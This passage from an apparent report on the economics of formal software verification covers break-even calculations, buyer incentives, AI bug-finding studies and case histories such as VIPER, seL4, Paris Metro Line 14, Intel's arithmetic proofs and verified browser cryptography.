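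Sellers can limit such costs by dividing a product into small parts with simple interfaces. A study of seL4 and other large proofs found that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). If a specification of 1,000 lines is split into ten independent ones of 100 lines, the total proof should shrink to about a tenth, since 10 × 100² is a tenth of 1,000². *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) recommends this approach for operating systems built on seL4. The saving will be smaller if many extra specifications are needed to describe how the parts work together.

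The number of products that share a specification matters as much as the number of versions. Every library that implements the same encryption standard can use the same formal version of it. If that version and its proof tools cost $500,000, splitting the cost among a hundred products would bring it to $5,000 each. A hospital that commissions a scheduler for its own unusual rules has to pay the full cost itself.

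## Find out what buyers will pay for

A proof is worth buying only if it saves the customer more than it costs. Most of the saving comes from failures that never happen, so the saving is much harder to measure than the cost.

### The break-even condition

The break-even condition compares the gain and the cost for one customer over one year. Verification pays when

```
s(p0 − p1)L + K  >  C/N + D + Q + U

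p0 = chance of a failure in a year without the proof
p1 = chance of a failure in a year with the proof
L  = loss if the failure happens
s  = share of that loss that falls on whoever pays for the proof
K  = saving on certification or insurance
C  = yearly share of the cost of the specification and the proof
N  = number of customers
D  = cost of delay
Q  = cost of lost speed, accuracy or features
U  = cost of upkeep
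```

K, D, Q and U are amounts per customer per year. A proof rarely reduces p1 to zero, because failures can still come from the trusted base or from behaviour that the specification doesn't cover.

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads files sent by strangers. A break-in through the tool would cost $2 million, and the proof cuts the yearly chance of a break-in from 2% to 0.5%. That prevents an expected loss of 0.015 × $2 million = $30,000 a year. The customer would bear 40% of the loss, and the rest would fall on people whose data the attackers steal. The customer therefore saves $12,000, plus $1,000 on insurance, for a total of $13,000 a year.

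The seller spreads the cost of a $190,000 proof over two years, so C is $95,000 a year, or $1,900 for each of 50 customers. Updating the proof every two weeks at $2,000 each time costs $52,000 a year, or $1,040 per customer. If delay costs each customer $500 and a slight loss of speed costs $1,000, the total is $4,440 per customer. These figures are illustrative, and small changes to them can reverse the result.

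| Case | Gain per customer | Cost per customer | Does the proof pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $13,000 | $4,440 | Yes |
| The customer bears only 10% of the loss | $4,000 | $4,440 | No |
| The loss of speed costs $10,000 a year | $13,000 | $13,440 | No |
| The seller has 10 customers | $13,000 | $16,200 | No |

With 50 customers, the seller falls just short of covering the cost of the proof in the second and third cases. Nine more customers would be enough in either case.

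The condition also sets the price range. In the first case, the customer should be willing to pay up to $11,500 more a year for the verified tool, which is the gain minus the costs of delay and lost speed. The seller needs $2,940 to cover the proof and its upkeep. If a single $2 million loss would bankrupt a customer, that customer may pay more than these averages suggest, for the same reason people buy insurance.

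A seller can estimate the right-hand side fairly well but can only guess p0, p1 and L. Customers make their own guesses and often put the benefit close to zero.

### What Galois heard on sales calls

Most of Galois' sales calls end without a project. Galois thinks that engineers are mostly rational and that many projects aren't worth their cost to the client, though some advocates of formal methods blame conservative engineers or tools that are hard to use. Research funding paid for famous successes such as seL4 and CompCert, so they show that verified software is possible but not that a customer would have paid for it.

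Many clients already expect bugs, and have budgeted for fixing them or designed their systems to keep working despite them. Even some makers of aircraft and vehicles do this. One maker of high-assurance systems believed that its product was already more reliable and secure than its competitors', and that these qualities neither won nor lost it any sales. Such a client treats the first term of the break-even condition as zero, so any extra cost is too much.

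The same company had a serious problem with compliance testing. It couldn't sell its product until its engineers had written millions of tests by hand, which slowed releases and made the work hard to staff. For this client, K is large even though the value of correctness is close to zero. If its certifier accepted proofs in place of some of the tests, a verified tool would save money the company already spends every year.

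Galois prefers to start with a small project that finds a few bugs or secures one component, then propose a larger one, because the main benefit of a proof arrives late. AI makes this easier. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model is useful before much has been proved about it, because engineers can use it as a reference for fuzzing, regression tests and code generation. But a customer can take these early benefits and never pay for the proof.

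Successful projects can also disappoint, because the caveats disappear as people pass on the result. Galois gives the client's engineers technical results with technical caveats. The engineers give their chief technology officer simplified versions of both. The officer passes on only the simplified results, and the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. Nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Three months later the client finds a terrible bug that the theorem never covered, and blames Galois.

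These observations come from one company, Galois, and were first presented in a talk in late 2024. AI has since made large proofs much cheaper, so the company's account of the costs is more dated than its account of the benefits. Galois sells verification, so it has little reason to understate the demand for it.

### What practitioners said in interviews

Many people who do verification for a living also doubt that it pays. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 practitioners from 17 institutions and analysed 29 of the interviews, excluding one person who lacked relevant experience. Nine of the 30 worked in industry and the rest in universities or the public sector, though 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. The researchers identified five barriers to wider use.

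| Barrier | Related answers, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Verification often costs more than it is worth | 10 raised costs and benefits as an obstacle |
| Specifications and annotations add a lot of work | 7 said requirements are hard to express formally |
| The work needs expertise and a different way of thinking | 19 said the expertise required holds back adoption |
| Automation both helps and frustrates | 10 wanted more of it, and 9 described automated tools as black boxes |
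| Proofs are hard to maintain as code changes | 12 raised maintenance |

The counts show how many people brought up each point in an open conversation. Someone who didn't mention maintenance may still think it matters.

AI agents can now do much of the work involved in the last four barriers, but they help less with the first, which depends partly on what a failure would cost the customer. When asked where verification is useful, 22 interviewees cited critical software, which means a large L in the break-even condition. Eight mentioned widely used code, which means a large N. Eleven said the requirements must be well defined.

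Twelve interviewees described finding bugs as a success. This is awkward for a seller, because a proof about an already correct program reveals no bugs, so the customer pays for confidence and sees no visible result. Fifteen interviewees also had trouble explaining their work to non-experts.

The sample probably understates the resistance among ordinary developers, because everyone in it used verification or helped others use it, and 17 of the 30 had helped build the tools they used. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers at the defence company BAE Systems who had little interest in any tool that required them to learn a new specification or annotation language. When Li and colleagues tried one such tool, a five-line loop that added up the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotation. An AI agent could write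 those seven lines today, but the engineers may still not understand them.

### Why buyers don't pay for quality they can't see

Customers who can't tell a strong theorem from a weak one have the problem that the economist George Akerlof described in the used-car market in 1970. Sellers know which cars are "lemons", bad cars that look fine, but buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects the average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average gets worse. In 2001 the security researcher Ross Anderson applied the argument to security products. Every vendor says its product is secure, and buyers can't check, so they won't pay extra for the ones that are.

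Suppose ten companies sell file readers labelled "formally verified". Five have proved functional correctness, which costs them $4,000 per customer and is worth $6,000 to the customer. The other five have proved something trivial, which costs $100 and is worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay at most the average value, $3,000. The five good sellers lose money at that price, so they leave or switch to trivial proofs. Buyers then learn to pay nothing for the label, and trades that would have benefited both sides don't happen.

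The good sellers stay only if

```
(share of sellers with a strong proof) × $6,000  ≥  cost of a strong proof
```

If a strong proof costs $4,000 per customer, at least two thirds of the sellers must be honest. If it costs $1,000, one in six is enough. AI makes trivial proofs nearly free, which lowers the share of strong ones, but it also makes strong proofs cheaper.

Verified software has one big advantage over used cars, because an outside auditor can recheck the proof and read its assumptions. If fifty customers split the cost of an audit at the $31,000 estimated earlier for Signal, each would pay $620. This works only if the seller publishes the proof, the customers trust the auditor, and the engineers pass the auditor's caveats on to whoever signs the contract.

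A warranty can convey the same information to a buyer who can't read formal logic. If the seller of the file reader promises to cover a whole $2 million loss, the promise costs an average of $10,000 a year per customer when the annual chance of a break-in is 0.5%, and $40,000 when it is 2%. The seller with the strong proof can therefore offer the warranty at a lower cost. But a start-up with $3 million couldn't cover two claims, so a large company or an insurer would have to back the warranty.

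### Losses that fall on other people

Even a well-informed buyer ignores losses that somebody else bears. In the example, the proof prevents $30,000 of expected harm per customer each year. A customer who bears 10% of that harm counts only $3,000 of it, so they turn down a proof that costs $4,440, even with the insurance saving. Economists call the remaining $27,000 an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. Publicity about stolen data may shift some of that cost back to the customer, but people often can't tell which company leaked their data.

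Even a buyer who bears the whole loss shouldn't spend that much on preventing it. The best-known calculation is in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In it, a company faces an expected loss E, the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage. It can spend z on extra security, and each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

In one version, each dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains, so the expected loss falls to E·e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The company wants the lowest total of spending and remaining loss:

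```
total cost                     = z + E·e^(−kz)
lowest when                      k·E·e^(−kz) = 1
so the best spending is        z = ln(kE)/k
and its share of the loss is   z/E = ln(kE)/(kE)
```

The expression ln(x)/x has a maximum of 1/e, or about 0.37, at x = e, so the company should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss. At that maximum it also leaves 37% of the loss in place, because removing more would cost more than it saves. According to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for the other family of risk curves they studied.

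In the file-reader example, the expected loss without the proof is 2% of $2 million, or $40,000 a year. A customer who bears 40% of that has an expected loss of $16,000, so the ceiling is about $5,900 for all extra security against this loss, including backups, monitoring and staff training. The proof costs $4,440, which would take three quarters of that budget.

Gordon and others later added outside losses to the model. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the company by at most 37% of the expected outside loss. Here that loss is $24,000, so counting it could add at most about $8,800 per customer to the budget.

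The 37% rule is less reliable for proofs than for most security spending. The model assumes smooth, diminishing returns, but a proof gives little protection until it is complete. If a complete proof costs 60% of the expected loss and removes nearly all of it, and nothing cheaper works, the proof is clearly worth buying. Jan Willemson challenged the 37% figure in 2006, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006). Yuliy Baryshnikov proved in 2012 that the rule holds for a more general version of the model, but that version still has conditions on how the risk falls as spending rises.

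The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but real attackers choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who invests when an attack looks profitable. In many cases, the defender should then spend more than Gordon and Loeb recommend, sometimes as much as the entire potential loss. For a tool that faces deliberate attacks, 37% is a rough guide to what a cautious finance department will approve, and it may be too low.

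### Cheaper ways to find the same bugs

The p0 in the break-even condition is the failure rate after the customer has taken every cheaper precaution that makes sense. Galois ranks code review, documentation and ordinary tests as the cheapest, then fuzzing and property-based testing, then full proofs. A client with no test suite should usually write one before buying a proof. By contrast, most of AWS LibCrypto's code came from OpenSSL, and people had audited it for years before Galois verified it. Galois admits that selling proofs only to clients who have exhausted every other option limits the market to very few components.

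AI has made the cheaper methods much stronger. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities, some decades old, in projects that fuzzers had tested for millions of hours of computing time.

Crashes are relatively easy to detect automatically. Logic bugs, where a program runs normally but breaks one of its own rules, are harder, and until recently they gave proofs a clear advantage. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four widely used open-source projects, including the database SQLite, and gave the model the code from before each fix. The model had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs in each. It succeeded if an input made the old and fixed versions behave differently.

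In the blind trials, the model had to work out for itself what rule the code should obey. In the informed trials, the researchers told it the rule. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results for the model Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
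| The model argues informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The model guides symbolic execution, which solves for inputs that reach a given point | 0 | 13, of which the symbolic execution engine confirmed 2 |
| The model helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

Informal proofs succeeded on 8 of the 21 bugs, and on all 21 when the model was told the rule. Much of the benefit of verification may therefore come from writing the specification, which a customer can get without paying for a machine-checked proof. Newer models also need less help. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs blind by reviewing the code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one.

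The researchers chose bugs they knew existed, so the score measures how many known bugs a method finds. A cautious buyer also needs to know how many unknown bugs it leaves, which the study didn't measure. An informal argument can also be wrong without any checker rejecting it. The models may have seen some of these public bugs in training, but memory can't explain the undisclosed bugs the researchers went on to find in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler.

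Google's experience suggests that a company using only one good bug-finding tool would miss many bugs that another could find. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that search new code in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. From April to September 2026, the AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped, though Groß estimates from separate experiments that the overlap could be about 60%. Groß doesn't compare the cost per bug, because Google hasn't tuned either system for it.

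People also have to review the bugs that tools report. Anthropic now scans open-source projects free of charge if they sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning important projects had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Traditional tools have the same problem. At BAE Systems, automatic code analysers that needed no annotations produced over 160,000 warnings, many of them about bugs that might not exist.

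Someone then has to fix the real bugs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to repair six serious vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. The researchers chose complex vulnerabilities on purpose, so the models may do better on simpler ones. For now, though, repair can still cost money even when scanning is free.

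Some of the bugs may not be worth fixing. Keles, who builds testing tools, filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and began to wonder whether they mattered. Keles (2026) worries in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* that a bug may not be important if billions of people have never hit it. This is a strong argument against paying for either the scan or the proof when only trusted staff use the tool.

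Cheap substitutes can make a proof of the file reader not worth buying. If AI scanning cuts the yearly chance of a break-in from 2% to 1%, the proof lowers it by only another half a percentage point. The customer's gain from the proof then falls from $13,000 to $5,000, barely above the cost of $4,440. If scanning cuts the chance to 0.8%, the gain is $3,400, which is less than the proof costs.

### Whether AI makes a proof worth more

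Attackers can use the same tools, which pushes p0 back up. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes how an unreleased model built five complete attacks on widely used software, including browsers and operating systems. Several of the attacks needed little or no action by the victim.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose a race to find bugs, because an attacker needs only one good bug and a defender has to find them all. Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds that number alarming because attackers could have found the same bugs. It proposes proving that critical components such as access controls and cryptography are free of whole classes of bugs.

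The Mozilla figures also support the opposite conclusion. Those 423 bugs have been fixed, and a defender who scans code before release sees it before any attacker does. If software stopped changing, repeated scans might eventually remove most of the bugs that AI can find. But software keeps changing, and Google's two systems still found dozens of vulnerabilities over six months in one of the world's most heavily tested programs. The case for proof is therefore strongest for code that is exposed to untrusted users and changes often, as long as its specification stays the same.

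A proof about one component is worth much less if attackers can go round it. Suppose a product has ten components exposed to attack, each with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Proving one component perfectly secure lowers that to about 8.6%, and the reduction is smaller if attackers then spend their time on the other nine. Proving a file reader secure gives the buyer far more for the same money if it is the only way into the system. Galois has a commercial interest here, but its sales experience is a useful check on the argument. Stronger attackers raise the value of security, but a client that has never lost a sale over security may ignore it until an attack succeeds.

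AI-written code also makes checking more important, because companies produce more of it than people can read. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of producing work falls much faster than the cost of verifying it. Verification here means people checking what AI has done, which is broader than formal proof. As the gap grows, a company gains by using unchecked AI work, and the hidden risk falls largely on others. Checking with a second AI can give false confidence, because both systems may share the same blind spots.

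A proof checker doesn't share an AI's blind spots, so people only need to read the specification and the rest of the trusted base. If AI greatly increases the amount of unread code, tools that reduce how much people need to read should become more valuable.

Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell guaranteed results instead of software. Catalini calls this "liability as a service", as quoted in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*. The seller would need enough money to pay for failures and good enough evidence to keep them rare, and a machine-checked proof could be part of that evidence. This prediction comes from a theoretical model and doesn't show that customers already pay for such guarantees.

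In the model, each company decides how much to spend on checking by weighing that expense against the share of the damage it will have to pay for. The more AI work it uses, the more it should spend. But a company that pays for none of the damage spends as little as it can, however cheap checking becomes.

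## Compare with verified products that sold and that did not

Companies have sold verified products since the late 1980s, and the results give a rough check on the break-even condition. The VIPER microprocessor had almost no buyers, and the seL4 kernel took 15 years to reach a mass-produced car. Verified metro software, processor arithmetic and browser cryptography, however, became part of products that millions of people use.

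### VIPER, the chip sold as proved

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER chip in the 1980s for equipment whose failure could kill people. A team of three, led by John Cullyer, wanted to prove the design correct down to its logic gates. They described the chip at four levels of detail and planned to prove that the lower levels correctly implemented the higher ones. The top level described what each instruction did, and the bottom level was detailed enough to control the equipment that made the chips.

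According to the sociologist MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*, the VIPER microprocessor moved towards the market in 1987 and 1988, before anyone had finished the proof. Charter Technologies, a small English company, signed a contract to sell and support VIPER's software tools, and the technical press announced that mathematicians had proved the chip free of design faults. NASA then commissioned the verification specialists Brock and Hunt to examine the claim. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), they found only one complete machine-checked proof, which the final argument for the chip did not use.

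| Link in the argument | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to second level | Machine-checked proof of over a million steps | None, but the final argument bypassed this link |
| Top level to third level (the main components) | Partial proof of over 7 million steps | Nobody finished it |
| Third level to logic gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | Nobody proved that the patterns covered every case |

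Cullyer had proved the link between the top two levels by hand in three weeks. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University spent six months redoing it with a proof checker and found that the second-level description was wrong. Its test for illegal instructions checked the previous instruction instead of the one the chip had just fetched. The mistake never reached the chips, because the team had written that level only for the proof.

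The simulation at the bottom sensibly skipped inputs that could not affect the result. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, so an engineer need not test both values of the other. This shortcut eliminates few tests for addition, and two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion possible combinations, so the team tested the arithmetic unit in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the connections between them.

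Charter sued the Ministry in January 1991, alleging, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no court decided what counts as a proof. The Ministry had paid for the research, but Charter bore much of the commercial loss.

A complete proof would probably not have rescued VIPER. According to MacKenzie, potential customers didn't want to give up familiar processors, even ones with known bugs, for a new chip and new software. VIPER was also too simple and slow for many uses. Brock and Hunt note that it had no interrupts, the signals that let a device such as a sensor or keyboard interrupt a running program, so a program had to keep checking each device. In the break-even condition, Q was large. The gain from the proof was also smaller than a count of rival chips' bugs would suggest, because engineers can work around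 bugs they know about.

The government did not create a market either. In 1988 a minister expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. But government policy prevented the Ministry from requiring its suppliers to use the chip. MacKenzie counts one defence project and one civil customer, for a railway-crossing system in Australia. By May 1991, the Ministry was using VIPER in none of the safety-critical computer systems it controlled, though nobody had found an error in the design (minister's answer, Hansard 1991).

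### seL4 and its unverified relatives

seL4 had neither of VIPER's worst problems. Its developers finished the functional correctness proof in 2009, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says that the kernel sets the standard for speed among microkernels. Since 2014 anyone has been able to use the code and proofs free of charge. Yet most of the finished deployments that Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, describe are military. They include a communication device approved for information classified up to secret.

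The unverified kernel OKL4 did far better, going into more than two billion phones. Trustworthy Systems describes it as an earlier variant of seL4. Open Kernel Labs, the company that sold it, became part of the defence contractor General Dynamics in 2012. In a paper on the Trustworthy Systems site, General Dynamics and the Australian research organisation behind seL4 then described their success with the earlier kernels and wrote, "We plan to do the same with seL4". According to Heiser's blog, microkerneldude (2014), General Dynamics closed Open Kernel Labs' Sydney office in 2014, and the office's core engineers founded a new company to continue selling OKL4.

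This comparison is unusually close because many of the same people worked on both kernels, but OKL4 had a head start. Heiser's group began working with the phone-chip maker Qualcomm about five years before the seL4 proof was complete. By then, a phone maker would have had to pay to switch, and few phone buyers would have noticed the difference.

QNX, an operating system used in cars, is built on an unverified microkernel. It brought its owner, BlackBerry, $72.3 million in one quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier (Quartz, 2026). Heiser points out that QNX has had critical vulnerabilities, but its sales have still grown, as Galois' clients would have predicted.

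seL4's main handicap is the amount of work left to the customer. The kernel has no file system, no networking and no device drivers, so Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Building a good system on it takes rare expertise. Most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of Heiser's university, UNSW Sydney. DARPA (2025), the US defence research agency that funded much of the work on seL4, likewise attributes the slow spread of verified software in defence to the complexity of implementing it.

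The Chinese carmaker NIO shows how much this costs. Its seL4 team grew from two or three people in 2021 to about 40, according to Qu's *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (2024). The first car with the resulting system, the ONVO L60, went into mass production in September 2024. At the salary assumed earlier, 40 people cost $10 million a year, twice the estimated cost of the whole seL4 proof. Salaries in China are probably lower, but the proof was clearly not NIO's main expense. All of the company's vehicle software, including the seL4 component, took over 23,000 person-months according to 42HOW's *NIO's SkyOS* (2025), almost 100 times the 20 person-years usually quoted for the proof.

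NIO uses the seL4 system to control the vehicle body and a modified version of Android for the dashboard screens. NIO's Onvo brand, which sells the L60, delivered 108,000 cars of all models in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Onvo, How Will It Support NIO's Second Half?*. This figure indicates the possible scale but isn't a count of cars with seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* also lists a voice system for air traffic controllers, and adds that many users can't make their products public.

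Those users also had reason to stay quiet because nobody charged them. Australian taxpayers paid for the original proof, and DARPA and some companies funded later work. In May 2021 the Australian research agency CSIRO dropped the team, and staff had job offers within days. UNSW paid their salaries for the rest of the year. Heiser recalls in *The seL4 Foundation* that companies the team had never heard of, already building seL4 into products, then joined the foundation that supports the kernel. Its membership revenue rose tenfold in about two months. Some companies evidently would pay to keep the verified kernel alive, but only when they thought they might lose it.

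Heiser had expected someone to produce a rival verified kernel within three to five years of the seL4 proof. A decade after the proof, he wrote on his blog that he had overestimated the competition (microkerneldude, 2019). seL4 was competing with unverified kernels that came with more of what customers needed.

### Driverless trains in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical software using the B method. Engineers using this method start with an abstract model and turn it into a program in small steps, proving at each step that the more detailed version does only what the previous one allows.

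In a simplified example, the model might state the invariant that no section of track holds more than one train. It has an operation "train t enters section s", which is allowed only if s is empty. The engineers must prove that the invariant still holds after the operation if it held before and s was empty. The next version replaces "s is empty" with a look-up in a stored list of occupied sections. The engineers must then prove that the list always includes every section with a train in it. The list may also include a few empty sections, which may make a train wait unnecessarily but puts nobody in danger.

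Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, gave figures for the project in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006). The engineers wrote about 115,000 lines of B, from which a tool produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. Software found about 92% of the 27,800 small proofs required, and people proved the rest in about seven person-months. At $250,000 a year, that is roughly $150,000, or less than $2 per line of Ada, compared with the estimated $670 per line for seL4. This excludes the cost of writing the model, which was probably much larger. The comparison still shows how much a team can save by designing software for proof from the start instead of proving a finished program.

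The proofs also replaced some testing that the builder would otherwise have paid for. Abrial reports that the team did no unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately, and relied on tests of the whole system. Matra and the line's operator, RATP, would have faced the consequences of a collision, so they had good reason to want strong evidence of safety. Siemens, which took over Matra's metro business, later used the method elsewhere, including on New York's Canarsie line.

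For Line 14, RATP bought a working train control system from a company that had found proof a practical way to build one. RATP didn't buy a proof on its own, and passengers didn't choose the line because of its proofs.

### Intel after the division bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip used a table to choose each digit of the answer, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. Intel estimated that the error affected one in nine billion random divisions. A tester who tried a billion random divisions would have had about a 10% chance of seeing it.

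Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips. It then used formal verification much more for arithmetic. By the time of its Core i7 processor, it had verified the entire part of the chip that carries out basic operations, and proof had replaced the usual tests designed to cover as many cases as possible. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) reports that this work took about 20 person-years.

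At the salary assumed earlier, 20 person-years cost $5 million, about 1% of the 1994 charge. The proof therefore paid for itself if it reduced the chance of another such loss by just over one percentage point, even without counting the savings from tests that Intel no longer needed. Intel would have borne most of that loss, so s was close to 1. Intel did the proof before manufacture, so it did not slow the chip down. The proof didn't cover everything that can go wrong in a processor, and in 2018 researchers revealed that many Intel chips could leak secrets through the timing of their operations.

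Intel's engineers could prove division correct because other engineers had already agreed what the answer should be. Reaching that agreement had taken years, even for arithmetic. MacKenzie describes a dispute in the committee that wrote the standard for calculations with fractions, over what a computer should do when a result is too close to zero to store in the usual format. One proposal rounded such results to zero, so if Y − X was very small, (Y − X) + X gave X. The other kept a less precise value, so the sum gave Y. The committee voted for the second proposal in 1980, and the standard received final approval in 1985.

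### Verified cryptography in browsers

Cryptographic code in web browsers needs fast arithmetic with very large numbers. One widely used method, Curve25519, works with remainders after division by p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Because 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19, a program can replace x·2²⁵⁵ + y with 19x + y, which is much smaller and has the same remainder. For example, with smaller numbers, 32 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 31, which is 2⁵ − 1. Since 100 = 3 × 32 + 4, its remainder is 3 + 4 = 7.

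Doing this on a real processor is the hard part. A 64-bit computer typically splits each 255-bit number into five pieces of 51 bits, multiplies the pieces and carries any excess from one to the next. A forgotten carry may cause a bug that appears for very few numbers. Random tests are unlikely to find it, but an attacker may be able to construct such a number.

In November 2017, Firefox began using verified code for Curve25519 from HACL*, a library developed mainly at the French research institute Inria and Microsoft Research. Mozilla (2017), in *Verified cryptography for Firefox 57*, reported that the new code was about 20% faster on 64-bit computers than the code it replaced.

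Google's Chrome adopted code from a different project, Fiat-Crypto, in 2018. Researchers at MIT had proved that a general recipe for this kind of arithmetic was correct, and their tool uses it to generate code for a particular p and processor type, so programmers didn't have to write and check new code by hand for each case. *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen et al., 2019) reports that the generated code was about as fast as the best hand-written C, though hand-tuned machine instructions were still faster for some operations.

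Research funding paid for most of this work. The browser makers received code that was at least as fast as comparable C and could replace the old functions without changes to the rest of the browser. Verified cryptography has spread since then. A presentation by SRI International (2025), a research institute that develops verification tools, lists cryptographic libraries and microprocessors among the products that engineers now verify almost routinely.

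### What the successes share

The successful cases suggest several conditions for a verified product to spread. The table shows whether each condition also held in the failed cases, and it lists NIO's use of the seL4 kernel separately from the kernel's first 15 years.

| Product | Small, stable component | Builder bears the loss | No loss of speed | Proof replaces tests or satisfies a certifier | Fits existing products |
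|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 software | Stable but not small | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of a complete system |
| Intel's arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Browser cryptography | Yes | Partly | Yes, for C code | No | Yes |
| VIPER | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| seL4, 2009 to 2024 | Yes | Rarely | Yes, on one core | Rarely | No |
| seL4 at NIO | Yes | Yes | Yes, on one core | Not yet | No, so NIO built the rest |

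A small, stable component is not enough to make a verified product sell, since VIPER and seL4 both had one. It may not be necessary either, because Line 14's 86,000 lines of code are more than ten times what the seL4 proof covers. The builder also doesn't have to bear the loss. Browser makers bear only part of the harm from a stolen password, but the proof cost them almost nothing and the code was fast, so even a small gain was enough to meet the break-even condition.

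A certifier that accepts proofs helped Line 14, but no certifier was involved in Intel's decision because Intel itself decided which tests it could drop. NIO went into production before certifying its core services, and Qu lists that certification as future work.

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is how much the customer had to change. A browser maker could swap one function for another, and buyers of a Pentium's successor installed the same programs as before. VIPER's customers needed new software, and seL4's had to build most of an operating system. The AWS authorisation engine fits the pattern too, because it replaced the old engine without requiring customers to rewrite their permission rules. CompCert fits only in part, because it accepts ordinary C programs but makes some customers' programs run slower.

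In each successful case, the company that adopted the proof also sold or ran the finished product, and did not need to persuade its customers that proofs matter. The maker of an AI scheduler could do the same by putting a verified checker inside an ordinary scheduling product and competing on price and features.

Six cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are all famous, so they may not represent verified products in general. Successful verification is also easy to overlook, because when it finds a bug, developers fix it and nothing measurable happens afterwards (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, *Software is Infrastructure*, 2025). A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, 2002) concluded that 50 years of work on proving programs correct had produced nothing of significant practical use, although Line 14 had been running for more than three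 years by then.

### Narrow AI tools that rely on trials

Narrow AI tools have a different kind of evidence. A strong example is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

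A hospital manager can use each of these numbers. The trial measures what patients and radiologists care about, and the saving in work starts immediately. A proof would add little, since nobody can specify a correct diagnosis, and certification against small changes to the image could do harm. In the earlier results for small photographs, the milder guarantee reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If a scan reader lost half as much, the loss would exceed the 6.7 points that AI gained in Sweden.

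Regulators in this market also accept evidence other than proofs. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices without requiring machine-checked proofs. A proof therefore saves the maker of a scan reader nothing on certification, so K is zero.

Trials also take time. The Swedish trial began in 2021, and its final results came almost five years later, partly because researchers had to wait to see which women developed cancer between screenings. If a company changes its AI model in the meantime, the trial's evidence is about an old version, much as a proof about code covers only the version that was verified. The delay puts a trial-tested tool at a disadvantage only if a competitor can provide equally relevant evidence sooner, and no proof about diagnosis yet offers that.

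Verified tools have a better chance against unverified ones where a trial is a poor substitute for proof, as with the rules a nurse scheduler must follow. They have less of an advantage among tools that read scans, where a trial is better evidence than a proof.

### Investment in verification companies

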